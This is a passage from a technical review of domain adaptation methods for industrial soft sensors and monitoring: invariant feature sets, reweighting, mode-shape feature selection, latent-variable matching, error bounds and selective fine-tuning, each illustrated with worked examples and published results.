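No subset passes in the last row of the table either, because the process that generates y has changed. Peters and colleagues offer a remedy for cases where such changes are rare. If that process changed in at most V of the source conditions, a subset can pass if it is invariant across all but V of them. An engineer with records from six seasons, at most one of which followed an equipment overhaul, could accept subsets that are invariant across five of them. This looser test will also let more wrong subsets pass.

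The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues needed 1.6 seconds to search every subset of ten features and could not do the same for 30. They suggest first discarding irrelevant features with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Alternatively, they suggest adding and removing one feature at a time, which takes about a second for 30 features but may miss the best subset.

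None of this establishes that the chosen features will keep the same relation to the target in the next condition. That has to be assumed, because nobody has labelled data from that condition yet, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that any useful guarantee is possible without a similar assumption.

### When an invariant set is worth the loss of accuracy

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on an invariant set of features has the lowest worst-case error over all target conditions in which that set stays invariant. This holds because in one of those conditions the remaining features are unrelated to the target, so a predictor that uses them can't do better than one that ignores them.

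An operator may care more about typical conditions than about the worst one. If we pool equal numbers of records from the source and sensor-offset conditions, the best linear predictor is 1.33·x1 + 0.33·(x2 − 1). Its mean squared error is 0.67 in both conditions, compared with 1.0 for 2·x1. In a new condition where x2 reads c too high, its error is 0.56 + (c − 1)²/9, so 2·x1 is better only if the offset is above 3 or below −1, which is outside the range the engineer has already seen.

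Rojas-Carulla and colleagues obtain a similar result for average performance. In their model, an extra feature equals the target times a coefficient, plus noise, and the coefficient varies between conditions. If the coefficient's mean is zero, the invariant predictor does at least as well as pooling on average. Otherwise, it is guaranteed to do better only when the coefficient varies enough. Their results on real data fit this pattern. The invariant predictor made fewer severe errors than pooling on data from yeast with single-gene deletions, but had no advantage on school records that differed little between schools.

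### Using features whose relation has changed

If the new condition supplies enough labels, the engineer can keep x2. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat the non-invariant features in the source records as missing data. They pool these records with the complete ones from the new condition and fit one joint normal distribution, alternating between filling in the missing values and re-estimating the distribution. The source records then help estimate how y depends on x1, while only the new records determine how x2 contributes. After the sensor offset, this would give x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 and bring the error back to 0.5. The method comes with no guarantee, but in simulations with six conditions and 900 labelled records from each, it beat a regression on the new condition alone in most runs and lost by only a little in the others.

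Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, need no labels from the new condition, and they allow the process that generates the target to change. They look for a set S of features for which

P(Y = y given X_S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ(x)),

where ρ_y is the same in all conditions and ψ may change but depends only on the inputs. Labelled source records determine ρ_y, and unlabelled readings from the new condition determine ψ.

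Their construction uses an effect of the target whose own mechanism is stable. Suppose that at full load, a vibration sensor averages 9 mm/s on faulty machines and 4 mm/s on healthy ones, and that this holds in every season. If p is the share of faulty machines at full load, the overall average there is 9p + 4(1 − p). When the average over unlabelled machines in a new season is 6, p must be 0.4. This holds even if faults at full load used to be much rarer, so the relation between load and faults has changed. In general,

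p(x) = (m(x) − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x)),

where g₁ and g₂ are the averages for the two classes at input x, taken from the source records, and m(x) is the overall average at x in the new condition. The earlier label-shift calculation for a vibration sensor is the same formula without x.

The method replaces one invariance assumption with another. If the sensor has drifted and reads 1 mm/s too high, the average is 7 and the estimated share of faults rises to 0.6. Choosing between x1 and x2 also means choosing which relation to the target to assume is stable, and records from several past conditions can show which has been stable so far.

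A target with L classes also needs at least L − 1 such effects, unless the user assumes a particular form for the class probabilities. In the version that Goddard and Xiang prove correct, S contains nothing that the target influences. In the example, the classifier would make the same prediction for every machine at full load, because it uses the vibration readings only through their average.

Goddard and Xiang choose the features by searching over pairs of sets, one for S and one for the stable effects. They pick the pair that minimises the estimated error in the new condition plus a penalty that grows when the average residuals of the effects differ between source conditions. In simulations with two classes and one stable effect, their method was about 95 percent accurate, compared with about 45 percent for an ordinary neural network. An earlier method that requires full invariance averaged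 about 50 percent because it seldom found a subset that met this requirement. The simulations changed the target's mechanism drastically and kept the effects' mechanisms fixed, so they measure the performance of Goddard and Xiang's method when its assumptions hold.

A test on a physical system is more informative. The researchers used readings from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which lamplight passes through two polarisers to a set of sensors. The target was the brightness of the lamp's green component, in three levels, and the three conditions restricted it to a low, medium or high range. They trained on two conditions and tested on the third. The neural-network version of their method was the most accurate in all three arrangements, while the ordinary classifiers averaged at most about 50 percent. However, the apparatus was built to be well understood and the interventions did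 not affect the relevant sensors, neither of which can be assumed in a plant with ageing instruments.

### Reweighting records to break correlations

Many plants have only one pool of records, not clearly divided by operating condition. *Stable learning* methods try to find dependable relations in such a pool by removing the correlations between inputs. *Stable Learning for Trustworthy Modeling in Industrial Processes With Small Samples* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to soft sensors.

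A misspecified model can give weight to a feature that has no effect on the target. Suppose an emission rises with load along a curve, and a valve opens as load rises but has no effect on the emission. A linear model in load alone makes errors that follow the curve. If valve position is added to the model, the regression may give it a nonzero coefficient because it helps to fit those errors. The predictions then go wrong when the plant changes how the valve follows the load. If valve position and load were independent in the training data, valve position could not help to fit the curve, and its coefficient would be close to zero.

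Reweighting can create approximate independence:

- Shuffle each column of the input table separately. Every input keeps its own distribution, but the links between inputs disappear.
- Train a classifier to tell shuffled rows from original ones.
- Weight each original row by the classifier's odds, w(x) = P(shuffled given x) / P(original given x).
- Fit a linear regression with these weights.

For example, two on–off inputs might each be on half the time and agree in 80 percent of the records. After shuffling, they agree in 50 percent. Records in which they agree get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the others get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the weighted data, the inputs agree half the time, as independent inputs would. The weighting reduces precision, since 300 records weighted this way are worth about 192 equally weighted ones.

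Cao and colleagues describe their aim as finding features whose relation to the target stays the same, but reweighting can't identify a feature like x2. The weights depend only on the inputs, so they change how much each input counts but not P(Y given X). In the two-sensor example, x1 + 0.5·x2 is the best prediction at every input, so with plenty of data any such weights give the same coefficients. This is consistent with the paper's theory, since the set of features the method is meant to find includes the target's direct effects as well as its causes, and x2 is a direct effect. Reweighting protects a misspecified model when the inputs start to vary differently, but not against a sensor offset.

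The method also needs a lot of data, because the classifier has to learn how the inputs depend on one another. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it works worst with small samples, which is when engineers most need it. They therefore add generated samples. They use the UMAP algorithm to compress the real records into a few dimensions while keeping neighbouring records close together, then interpolate between neighbours to create new points. One random forest (an average of many decision trees) converts each point back into a full set of inputs, and another, trained on the real records, predicts the target value.

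They tested the combination on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, predicting the concentration of one component in the purge gas from 33 variables. They trained on 300 records and tested under normal operation and a range of fault conditions, in which process parameters jumped, fluctuated or drifted. The table gives the root-mean-square error averaged over the test conditions.

| Method | Average error |
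|---|---|
| Least squares on 300 records | 2.66 |
| Reweighting alone | 3.52 |
| 5,000 generated samples alone | 1.59 |
| Generated samples and reweighting | 1.39 |

The full method's error was 47.8 percent lower than that of least squares and 12.5 percent lower than with generated samples alone. Reweighting the 300 real records without generated samples made the predictions a third worse. Adding the reweighting also made them worse with 500 or 2,000 generated samples instead of 5,000.

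About five-sixths of the improvement over least squares therefore came from the generated samples. The remaining gain of 0.20 is small compared with the standard errors of the two averages, 0.65 and 0.77, which reflect how much the error varied between test conditions. Without the differences for each condition, it's hard to say how consistent that gain was.

The generated samples contain no new measurements. Their target values come from a forest trained on the same 300 records. Cao and colleagues attribute the samples' benefit to regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting noise. Like other tree-based models, a forest can't predict beyond the range of its training data, so the generated samples can't represent a load at which the plant has never run.

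The other test used records from a catalytic cracking unit at a Canadian refinery, where the catalyst's activity changes as coke builds up on it and is burned off. The model predicted carbon dioxide emissions from 24 process variables, with 300 records for training and 700 for testing. Its error was 41.5 percent lower than that of the next-best method, XGBoost, a tree-based model that also used generated samples. XGBoost's predictions were consistently too high in the second half of the data, while the new method's stayed close to the measurements.

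### Choosing features by physical knowledge

When there are no labels to test which relations will carry over, researchers can sometimes use physics to judge. For example, in structural health monitoring, engineers look for damage in bridges, aircraft and machines from the way they vibrate. Records of damage are scarce, so engineers may want to train a classifier on one structure and use it on another. The usual features are natural frequencies, at which a structure vibrates most readily.

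Choosing features for such a transfer by comparing their distributions on the two structures can mislead, as Poole, Gardner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Physics-informed transfer learning for SHM via feature selection*. Suppose damage on the left of structure A lowers one frequency and damage on the right lowers another, while on structure B the reverse is true. The unlabelled readings from A and B could look identical, yet a classifier trained on A would get every damage location on B wrong. When monitoring begins, the new structure has usually supplied only healthy readings, and a match between healthy frequencies is even weaker evidence that they respond to damage in the same way.

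Poole and colleagues compare mode shapes instead. A mode shape describes how far each point of a structure moves when it vibrates at one of its natural frequencies. It also indicates where the structure bends most, and so where damage would change that frequency. If two healthy structures have similar shapes for a mode, damage in the same place should affect its frequency in a similar way. The measure is the modal assurance criterion,

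MAC = (aᵀb)² / ((aᵀa)(bᵀb)),

where a and b list the movements of corresponding points on the two structures. It is 1 for shapes that are proportional to each other and 0 for unrelated ones. For instance, the shapes (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0.2, −0.9) have a MAC of 0.98, while (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1.4, 1) have a MAC of 0. The selection rule rewards a high average MAC and a low classification error on the source structure, because a feature can transfer perfectly and still reveal nothing about damage.

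They first tested the measure on 20 simulated structures, each a chain of ten masses with one to three extra connections to the ground in random places. The classifier had to recognise the healthy state and damage at nine locations. Across 360 transfers between pairs of structures, the average MAC had a correlation of 0.82 with the classifier's accuracy. Two standard distances between unlabelled feature distributions had correlations of 0.04 and −0.14, whereas a useful distance would have a correlation close to −1. A distance that used the target labels reached −0.91, so mode shapes from healthy structures predicted accuracy nearly as well as labelled damage data.

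Selecting features this way raised accuracy moderately. Without any adjustment, the source classifier was right 10 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Rescaling all ten frequencies so that the healthy readings of both structures matched gave 45 percent. Selecting seven frequencies gave 58 percent, and a further alignment step gave 61 percent. Many of the structures respond to damage too differently for any choice of frequencies to work well.

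The results were better on two real helicopter blades, one of steel and one of carbon fibre. The researchers imitated damage by attaching small weights, using two sizes and two positions. The features were vibration amplitudes around each natural frequency, and the rule selected two of the eight modes.

| Features and adjustment | Steel to carbon fibre | Carbon fibre to steel |
|---|---|---|
| All modes, no adjustment | 15% | 38% |
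| All modes, rescaled | 71% | 58% |
| Selected modes, rescaled | 85% | 89% |
| Selected modes, rescaled and further aligned | 100% | 100% |

The further alignment used unlabelled readings from the new blade in its "damaged" states, which an operator would not have at the start. The experiment also made the damage as comparable as possible by placing weights proportional to each blade's mass at matching positions. Poole and colleagues caution that a crack grows differently in metal and in composite, so similar mode shapes would not be enough to transfer a crack detector between these blades. Measuring mode shapes requires many sensors and expert analysis, but an operator needs to do it only once, while the structure is undamaged.

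## When does aligning or sharing latent variables across conditions work?

Feature selection keeps or drops whole sensors, which wastes information when dozens of sensors respond to the same few causes. Engineers therefore often work with latent variables, each a weighted combination of many sensors. PCA finds the combinations that vary most. Partial least squares (PLS), a standard method for soft sensors, finds weights w that maximize the covariance between the score t = Xw and the target. It then subtracts what t explains and repeats. In the two-sensor example, the single latent variable x1 + 0.5·x2 contains all the sensors' information about y.

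There are two main ways to carry latent variables into a new condition. One is to look for directions along which the sensor readings vary in both conditions. The other is to train a representation whose distribution looks the same in both, so that a predictor built on it might work in both. Neither needs labels from the new condition. But as with an invariant feature set, the relation between the latent variables and the target has to stay the same, and matching distributions does not ensure that.

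### Matching distributions in the two-sensor example

A simple way to match the conditions is to centre each one by subtracting each sensor's average in that condition. Another is to use only combinations of sensors whose distribution has not changed. The table gives the mean squared error of the resulting source predictors, which use no target labels.

| Condition | No matching | Centring | Unchanged combinations only |
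|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmless shift | 0.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| (b) Sensor offset | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Real rise of 2 in y, same inputs as (b) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| (c) Hidden change | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both methods help after the sensor offset and do harm after a real rise in y, even though the inputs have the same distribution in both cases. After the harmless shift, centring removes a real rise of 6 in the target, and x2 − 2·x1 is the only combination whose distribution stays the same. This combination does not track x1, which made it a good monitor but also makes it a poor predictor.

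Labels remove most of this error. If an operator measures y 15 times and subtracts the average error, the expected squared error falls to about 0.53 in every row of the first two columns, and centring then gives no further improvement in this example.

### Finding directions that two modes share

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Dynamic Latent Variable Modeling for Quality Prediction of Multimode Processes*, proposed transfer dynamic latent variable regression (TDLVR). It is meant for a plant with many labelled records from its main mode and few from a new one. The method is dynamic because it predicts product quality from the latest s scores:

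û(k) = β₁·t(k) + β₂·t(k−1) + … + β_s·t(k−s+1).

TDLVR chooses the sensor weights w to meet three goals:

- Predict quality in the main mode, by minimising the squared gap between û and the measured quality.
- Find variation common to both modes. A second set of coefficients, the same in both modes, predicts each score from the previous s scores. The method maximises the correlation between these predictions and the actual scores, added over the two modes.
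- Match the spread of the predictions, by penalising the squared difference between the variance of û in the two modes.

The combined objective is to minimise

(δ/2) · (squared prediction error) − (correlation in main mode + correlation in new mode) + ½ · (difference in variance)²,

where δ sets the weight on prediction. Without the second goal, the method could choose a direction that predicts quality well in the main mode but has no regular pattern in the new one. The algorithm updates the weights and coefficients in turn until they settle, subtracts what the latent variable explains, and looks for the next one. To predict quality in the new mode, it applies the coefficients from the main mode to the new scores. It therefore assumes that quality depends on those scores in the same way in both modes.

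A second version uses labels to relax this assumption. It runs TDLVR on the labelled samples from the new mode, fits a dynamic PLS model to predict its errors from the sensor readings, and adds the predicted error to later predictions. This extends bias updating, which adds the same correction to every prediction.

Yang and colleagues first tested both versions on a simulated process with five sensors and three modes. The training data included 300 readings from each mode, and the second version also used 15 labels from the new mode. Both versions beat nine other methods in all six transfers between modes. However, the simulation calculated quality from the current and previous readings with the same formula in every mode. It had covariate shift but no concept shift, so an ordinary regression on those readings would have had the right form.

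They also predicted the melt index of polyethylene, which measures how easily the molten plastic flows and takes a laboratory six to eight hours to determine. The plant made three grades, and each had 45 to 80 training samples. TDLVR again had lower errors than the other methods, and the error correction usually reduced them further.

The grades had melt indices of 10–20, 30–50 and 240–350, so the target's distribution differed greatly between them. If the latent variables matched exactly, predictions for the highest grade would have the same range as those for the grade used in training. The correct level would have to come from a source such as the product specification or the first laboratory results.

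These experiments don't show how many labels the method needs, because Yang and colleagues did not vary the number. They also did not compare the method with a model trained only on the new mode's labels, so the results can't rule out negative transfer.

### Borrowing directions when a mode has few samples

The evidence on sample size is better for fault detection, which requires no target variable. In *Historical Information-aided Monitoring of Few-Sample Modes in Industrial Processes*, Wang, Lei and colleagues combine a few readings from a new mode with sensor correlations from earlier modes. PCA on a handful of readings can find a direction almost at right angles to the true one, so their method, orthogonal transferred projection, pulls the new directions toward those from earlier modes.

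They first find one set of directions, P_old, that describes all the earlier modes reasonably well. They then fit the new readings X by minimising

‖X − T(PQ)ᵀ‖² + λ · ‖P_old − ρPQ‖²,

where T holds the scores, P the new directions (at right angles to one another), Q a rotation and ρ a scale factor. The first term measures how badly the directions reproduce the new readings, and the second how far they are from the old directions. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary PCA on the new readings, while a very large λ keeps the old directions. The monitor tracks T² for the shared directions, and T² and SPE for what remains.

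In a simulation with 20 readings from the new mode, SPE detected 83 to 100 percent of the faulty readings, depending on the fault. With PCA fitted to the same 20 readings, SPE detected 22 to 79 percent. The T² statistic for the shared directions detected 5 to 26 percent. The old modes therefore helped mainly by describing normal variation, which made faults stand out in the remainder.

For one fault, Wang and colleagues varied the number of new readings from 10 to 100. Their method's detection rate levelled off at 30 readings, compared with 50 for three other methods that used historical data. PCA on the new readings alone was still improving as the number approached 100. They also tested the method on a hydrocracking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter fuels, using 188 variables and 30 readings from the new mode. The method's best statistic detected every faulty reading in each of three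 faults, whereas the best PCA statistic detected 100, 65 and 31 percent.

Wang and colleagues warn that forced transfer becomes harmful as data from the new mode accumulate, because the old directions are never exactly right. These results also do not establish how well the shared directions would predict product quality, because sensors can have the same correlations with each other in two modes but relate differently to the target, as in the hidden change.

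### Matching by a distance penalty

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic transfer partial least squares for domain adaptive regression*, add a penalty for differences between conditions to PLS. Let Z_S and Z_T hold the current and recent readings in the source and target conditions, and let v be the weights that turn them into a latent variable. For a single target y, the method minimises

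‖Z_S − y·vᵀ‖² + λ · |‖Z_S v‖²/n_S − ‖Z_T v‖²/n_T| + γ · (‖Ż_S v‖² + ‖Ż_T v‖²),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of records and Ż holds the changes from one record to the next. The first term ties the latent variable to the target in the source condition. The λ term penalises a difference in its variance between the two conditions, and the γ term penalises sudden jumps. Centring the data takes care of the means. With λ = γ = 0, the method becomes an existing dynamic form of PLS.

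The table compares PLS models with and without matching. The figures are mean squared errors in the target condition, and each row has a different scale. The wastewater results come from a later paper, *Nonlinear dynamic transfer partial least squares for domain adaptive regression* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024).

| Process | Static PLS | Static PLS with matching | Dynamic PLS | Dynamic PLS with matching |
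|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman simulation | 1.032 | 1.053 | 0.835 | 0.667 |
| Debutaniser column | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Sulphur recovery (× 1,000) | 2.52 | 2.46 | 1.42 | 0.59 |
| Wastewater simulation | 1.855 | 1.928 | 0.657 | 0.870 |

Using past readings reduced the error in all four cases. Matching made little difference to the static models. Three of the dynamic models improved greatly with matching, although the γ term may explain part of that. On the sulphur data, setting λ too high raised the error. The 2022 paper chose λ by cross-validation on labelled source data, which can't detect when matching starts to harm predictions in the target condition.

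Matching made predictions worse in the wastewater simulation, where models trained to predict nitrate in dry weather were tested in rain. The 2024 paper bases the penalty on the assumption that either the change in the sensors has no effect on the target or the target's distribution stays the same. Its example is different instruments measuring the same material. In the wastewater simulation, however, the reported errors and R² values imply that the variance of the nitrate level was about 70 percent higher in the rainy test data, so a penalty that equalises variance penalised a real difference. A nonlinear version with matching had the lowest error, 0.485, but it also used extra penalties and a more flexible model.

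### Matching with an adversarial classifier

An adversarial method replaces the fixed distance with a classifier that tries to tell source latent variables from target ones, much like the old-versus-new classifier used for monitoring. Training alternates between two steps. The classifier learns to separate the conditions, and the encoder, which computes the latent variables, adjusts to make the classifier's task harder. The encoder minimises

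(loss on its main task) − λ · (the classifier's loss).

The main task can be predicting the target or reconstructing the sensor readings. Daemi, Gopaluni and Huang use reconstruction in *Process Monitoring using Domain-Adversarial Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, with logistic regression as the classifier. In a simulation with 150 source and 40 target training readings, the method's estimates of two latent variables had concordance scores of 0.98 and 0.96 with the true values (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.35 and 0.80 for ordinary probabilistic PCA. The simulation drew the links between latent variables and sensors at random for each condition separately, so it is unclear what the two conditions had in common to transfer.

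The classifier determines what the method matches. Logistic regression separates groups with a straight boundary. If the latent variables have the same average in both conditions, it cannot use them to tell the conditions apart, even when their spread is very different. A neural network can detect more kinds of difference.

### Separating shared features from private ones

Some variation exists in only one condition, and forcing it to match across conditions can damage the predictor. *Self-Tuning Transfer Dynamic Convolution Autoencoder for Quality Prediction of Multimode Processes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the latent variables into a part shared by both modes and a private part for each mode. One encoder produces the shared features for both modes, and each mode has its own encoder for the private ones. The model is trained to reconstruct the sensor readings from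 the sum of the shared and private features, with a penalty that discourages overlap between them.

The method initially predicts quality using only the shared features. An adversarial classifier and a kernel distance (the MMD used in two-sample tests) make the distributions of these features similar across the two modes, and another penalty makes the features change over time according to the same rule. If labels from the new mode are available, the method adds a limited form of fine-tuning. It freezes the encoders and the shared predictor, then trains a small network to predict the remaining errors from the new mode's private features.

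The test used a facility that separates air, water and oil, with three modes and 16 input variables. The method had lower errors than eight other methods in all six transfers, both with and without labels. In the one transfer for which the paper states the gain from fine-tuning, 200 labels reduced the root-mean-square error by 2.84 percent. These labels were the first 200 readings, taken one per second, so they covered little more than three minutes of operation. Only one of the other methods used them, and no model was trained on them alone. Like the TDLVR experiment, this one shows that the method had lower errors than the other methods, but not that transfer was better than training a new model from scratch.

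### The error bound behind matching

The usual justification for matching is an error bound from a line of work that includes Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. For a classifier h with two classes, it has the form

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D + J.

R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the error rates of a classifier h in the source and target conditions. D is a distance between the conditions, the largest change from source to target in how often any two classifiers of the permitted kind disagree. J, the error of the best joint predictor, is the smallest total R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) that any single classifier h* of that kind can achieve.

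The proof compares h with h*:

- In the target condition, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
- They disagree in the target condition at most D more often than in the source condition.
- In the source condition, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

The bound is the sum of these terms. Source labels are enough to estimate R_S(h), and unlabelled readings are enough to estimate D, but estimating J requires target labels.

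A version in Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, replaces J with the average difference between the source and target relations. Ignoring sampling error, the target error of the source-trained classifier exceeds the best possible by at most

2 · (average difference between the two relations) + 2 · (total variation distance between the inputs).

This separates concept shift from covariate shift. Such bounds can be loose, however. In the two-sensor example, the harmless shift moves the inputs by a total variation distance of 0.87, which gives a bound of 1.73 on the extra error. That bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

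Matching reduces D, and training on source labels reduces R_S(h), but R_T(h) need not fall, because J depends on the latent variables and matching can increase it. Zhao and colleagues (2022) conclude that R_T(h) does fall, arguing that the remaining terms should be small for a good dynamic model.

### Matched distributions with every prediction wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a simple counterexample. It can be put in terms of a sensor reading x that is spread evenly over a range, where half the machines are faulty in each condition:

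| Condition | Range of x | Machine is faulty if | Latent variable z | Faulty in terms of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to 0 | x > −0.5 | x + 1 | z > 0.5 |
| Target | 1 to 2 | x < 1.5 | x − 1 | z < 0.5 |

The latent variable z is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both conditions, so D is zero. The rule "faulty if z > 0.5" makes no errors in the source condition and is wrong about every machine in the target condition. Any other rule based on z is also wrong in one condition wherever it is right in the other.

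Before matching, the single rule "faulty if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" was right in both conditions. Matching raised J from 0 to 1 because it discarded the information about which condition a reading came from. Setting z = 2 − x in the target condition would have matched the distributions equally well and made every prediction correct. Unlabelled readings can't show which mapping is right, but one labelled machine could. Poole and colleagues' example of damage on structures A and B has the same form.

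Matching also fails when the share of faulty machines changes. Suppose 20 percent are faulty in the source condition and 80 percent in the target condition. If z has the same distribution in both and the classifier is perfect on source data, the classifier will call 20 percent of the target machines faulty, so it must be wrong about at least 60 percent of the target machines. The 2019 paper proves a general limit of this kind, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that minimising source error while matching features is "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

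Aligning features across conditions can be worse than leaving them alone. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a problem where a classifier trained on source data works in the target condition, but matching the features makes it worse than random guessing. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains that removing information to bring the conditions closer can add an error that can't be observed without target labels. Matching can succeed only if, in both conditions, some representation has the same distribution and the same relation to the variable being predicted. Even then, a method may find a different representation whose distributions match just as well.

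### Limits on any label-free method

A better algorithm can't remove this problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied the assumptions that the input distributions are close, that one classifier of the permitted kind does well in both conditions, and that P(Y given X) stays the same. They proved that if either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions can't guarantee success for any method that lacks target labels. The third assumption, known as covariate shift, is therefore not enough on its own, since the source data may not cover the new inputs.

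They also showed that reweighting source records can greatly improve learning in one task and ruin it in another, even when the available data are the same. For example, suppose a model must make the same prediction for every machine. In the source condition, 60 percent of machines are type A and faulty, and 40 percent are type B and healthy. In the target condition, 90 percent are type B. The model predicts "faulty" without reweighting and "healthy" with it. Reweighting therefore raises accuracy in the target condition from 10 to 90 percent if type B machines are still healthy, but lowers it from 100 percent to zero if they have all become faulty.

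Unlabelled data can still help when the right assumptions hold. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, however, most of those samples can be unlabelled readings from the target condition, which usually cost much less than labelled ones.

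### What each method assumes and what labels can check

| Method | What has to stay the same | What labels from the new condition can check |
|---|---|---|
| TDLVR without labels | The relation between quality and the current and past scores | Whether its errors average zero and are unrelated to the scores |
| TDLVR with error correction | The relation between the errors and the sensors, after the labelled period | Errors on labelled samples kept out of the correction |
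| Orthogonal transferred projection | The main correlations between sensors; nothing about a target | Nothing about the directions; more normal readings can test those |
| Transfer PLS | P(Y given latent variables), and the mean and variance of the target | Prediction errors, and the mean and variance of the labels |
| Adversarial matching for prediction | P(Y given latent variables), and usually the distribution of the target | Prediction errors, and the distribution of the labels |
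| Shared and private features | P(Y given shared features), apart from an error that the private features can predict | Errors on labelled samples kept out of fine-tuning |

The easiest assumption to check is that the target's distribution has not changed. In the two-sensor example, the harmless shift raises the average of y by 6. The average of four labels has a standard error of 1.1, so an operator could usually tell from four labels that the data should not be centred.

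Checking P(Y given latent variables) takes more labels, because the average error can be zero even when the predictions are too high at low load and too low at high load. The labels also have to be representative, as in risk monitoring, and 200 labels from about three minutes at the flow facility may not be.

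## Which parameters should be kept and which refitted?

After the hidden change in the two-sensor example, the slopes of x1 + 0.5·x2 are still right and only the constant is wrong. If an operator keeps both slopes and estimates the constant by averaging the model's errors on n labelled readings, the expected squared error is

0.5 · (1 + 1/n).

If the operator instead refits both slopes and the constant by least squares on the same labels, it is

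0.5 · (1 + 1/n) · (n − 2)/(n − 4).

Re-estimating two slopes that were already right multiplies the expected error by the last factor, which is 3 with five labels and almost 1 with 50. With three or four labels, the expected error of the full refit is infinite.

Keeping the slopes is a mistake if they have changed. Suppose the effect of x1 on y rises from 2 to 3, while x2 still measures y correctly. The best predictor is then 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Refitting only the constant leaves an error of 0.5·x1 in every prediction, which adds 0.25 to the squared error however many labels the operator collects.

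| Labels | Constant only, after the hidden change | Constant only, after the slope change | Everything refitted, after either change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

With fewer than eight labels, correcting only the constant is better than a full refit, even when a slope is wrong. With more than eight, the full refit is better after the slope change but remains slightly worse after the hidden change. These figures also depend on the labels being representative. If all the labels came from readings with x1 near 2, predictions using the new constant after the slope change would be correct near x1 = 2 but off by 2 at x1 = −2.

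### Matching the refit to the kind of shift

A neural network may have millions of parameters, arranged in layers. The early layers turn raw inputs into features, and the last layer combines the features into a prediction. To fine-tune an existing network, engineers continue training it on new data, usually updating either every layer or only the last few. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead fine-tuned one block of layers at a time, and found that the best block depends on the kind of shift.

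They explain this with a two-layer network,

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx),

where B and v hold the weights of the first and last layers and φ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the new inputs are a distorted version of the old ones, x_new = A·x_old, where A is invertible and the target stays the same. Replacing B with B·A⁻¹ undoes the distortion exactly. Changing v may not be enough, because the old first layer may discard information that matters in the distorted inputs.

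Now suppose the inputs stay the same and the target is multiplied by t. Multiplying v by t solves the problem, but changing B may not. For example, if t is negative and every weight in v is positive, no choice of B can produce a negative prediction.

The sensor offset resembles the distorted inputs. In the linear two-sensor model, subtracting 2 from x2 has the same effect as subtracting 1 from the prediction. In a nonlinear network, the two corrections have different effects, so it matters which layer the engineer changes.

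Lee and colleagues tested the idea on two natural shifts, among others. In Camelyon17, the images come from a new hospital and look different mainly because of lighting and processing. In FMoW, a network that identifies 62 types of building and land use in satellite images is applied to Africa, where the buildings themselves look different. For fine-tuning, they used 100 labelled images from the new hospital in Camelyon17 and 62 from Africa in FMoW. The table gives accuracy in the new condition, in percent. Each column uses one training algorithm, SGD or AdamW, for both the source training and the fine-tuning.

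| Layers fine-tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | FMoW, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 | 96.2 | 41.7 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 | 96.4 | 29.2 |
| Embedding (the first layer) | 95.6 | 36.0 | 96.9 | 41.8 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 | 95.0 | 26.7 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 | 96.6 | 46.1 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 | 96.7 | 42.6 |

With SGD, the results fit the theory. The embedding layer, which processes the raw image, was the best layer to refit when the images' appearance changed, and later blocks were best when the images' content changed. With AdamW, the Camelyon17 model was already 96.2 percent accurate before refitting, and refitting the embedding layer added only 0.7 points. Most of the 9-point gain with SGD therefore seems to have made up for a weaker starting model. On FMoW, the last three blocks were still the best choice with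 AdamW, and fine-tuning everything lowered accuracy by 12 points. A larger network avoided this drop, with 52.9 percent accuracy after fine-tuning all layers and 52.4 percent after fine-tuning the last three blocks.

Refitting the wrong layers can lower accuracy far more than refitting too many. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one block of an image classifier and then fine-tuned different parts of it. When the noise was in the first block, fine-tuning that block gave 92.5 percent accuracy, fine-tuning everything gave 87.8 percent, and fine-tuning only the last layer gave 33.7 percent.

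### Choosing the layers automatically

An operator who doesn't know what has changed can fine-tune each block separately and choose the version that performs best on held-out labels from the new condition. Across seven image datasets, Lee and colleagues found that this method averaged 82.7 percent accuracy, compared with 79.8 percent for fine-tuning all layers. It requires one training run per block and enough held-out labels to tell which version is best.

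Lee and colleagues also tried two rules that choose layers from the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in each weight. The first rule computes

‖gradient‖ / ‖weights‖

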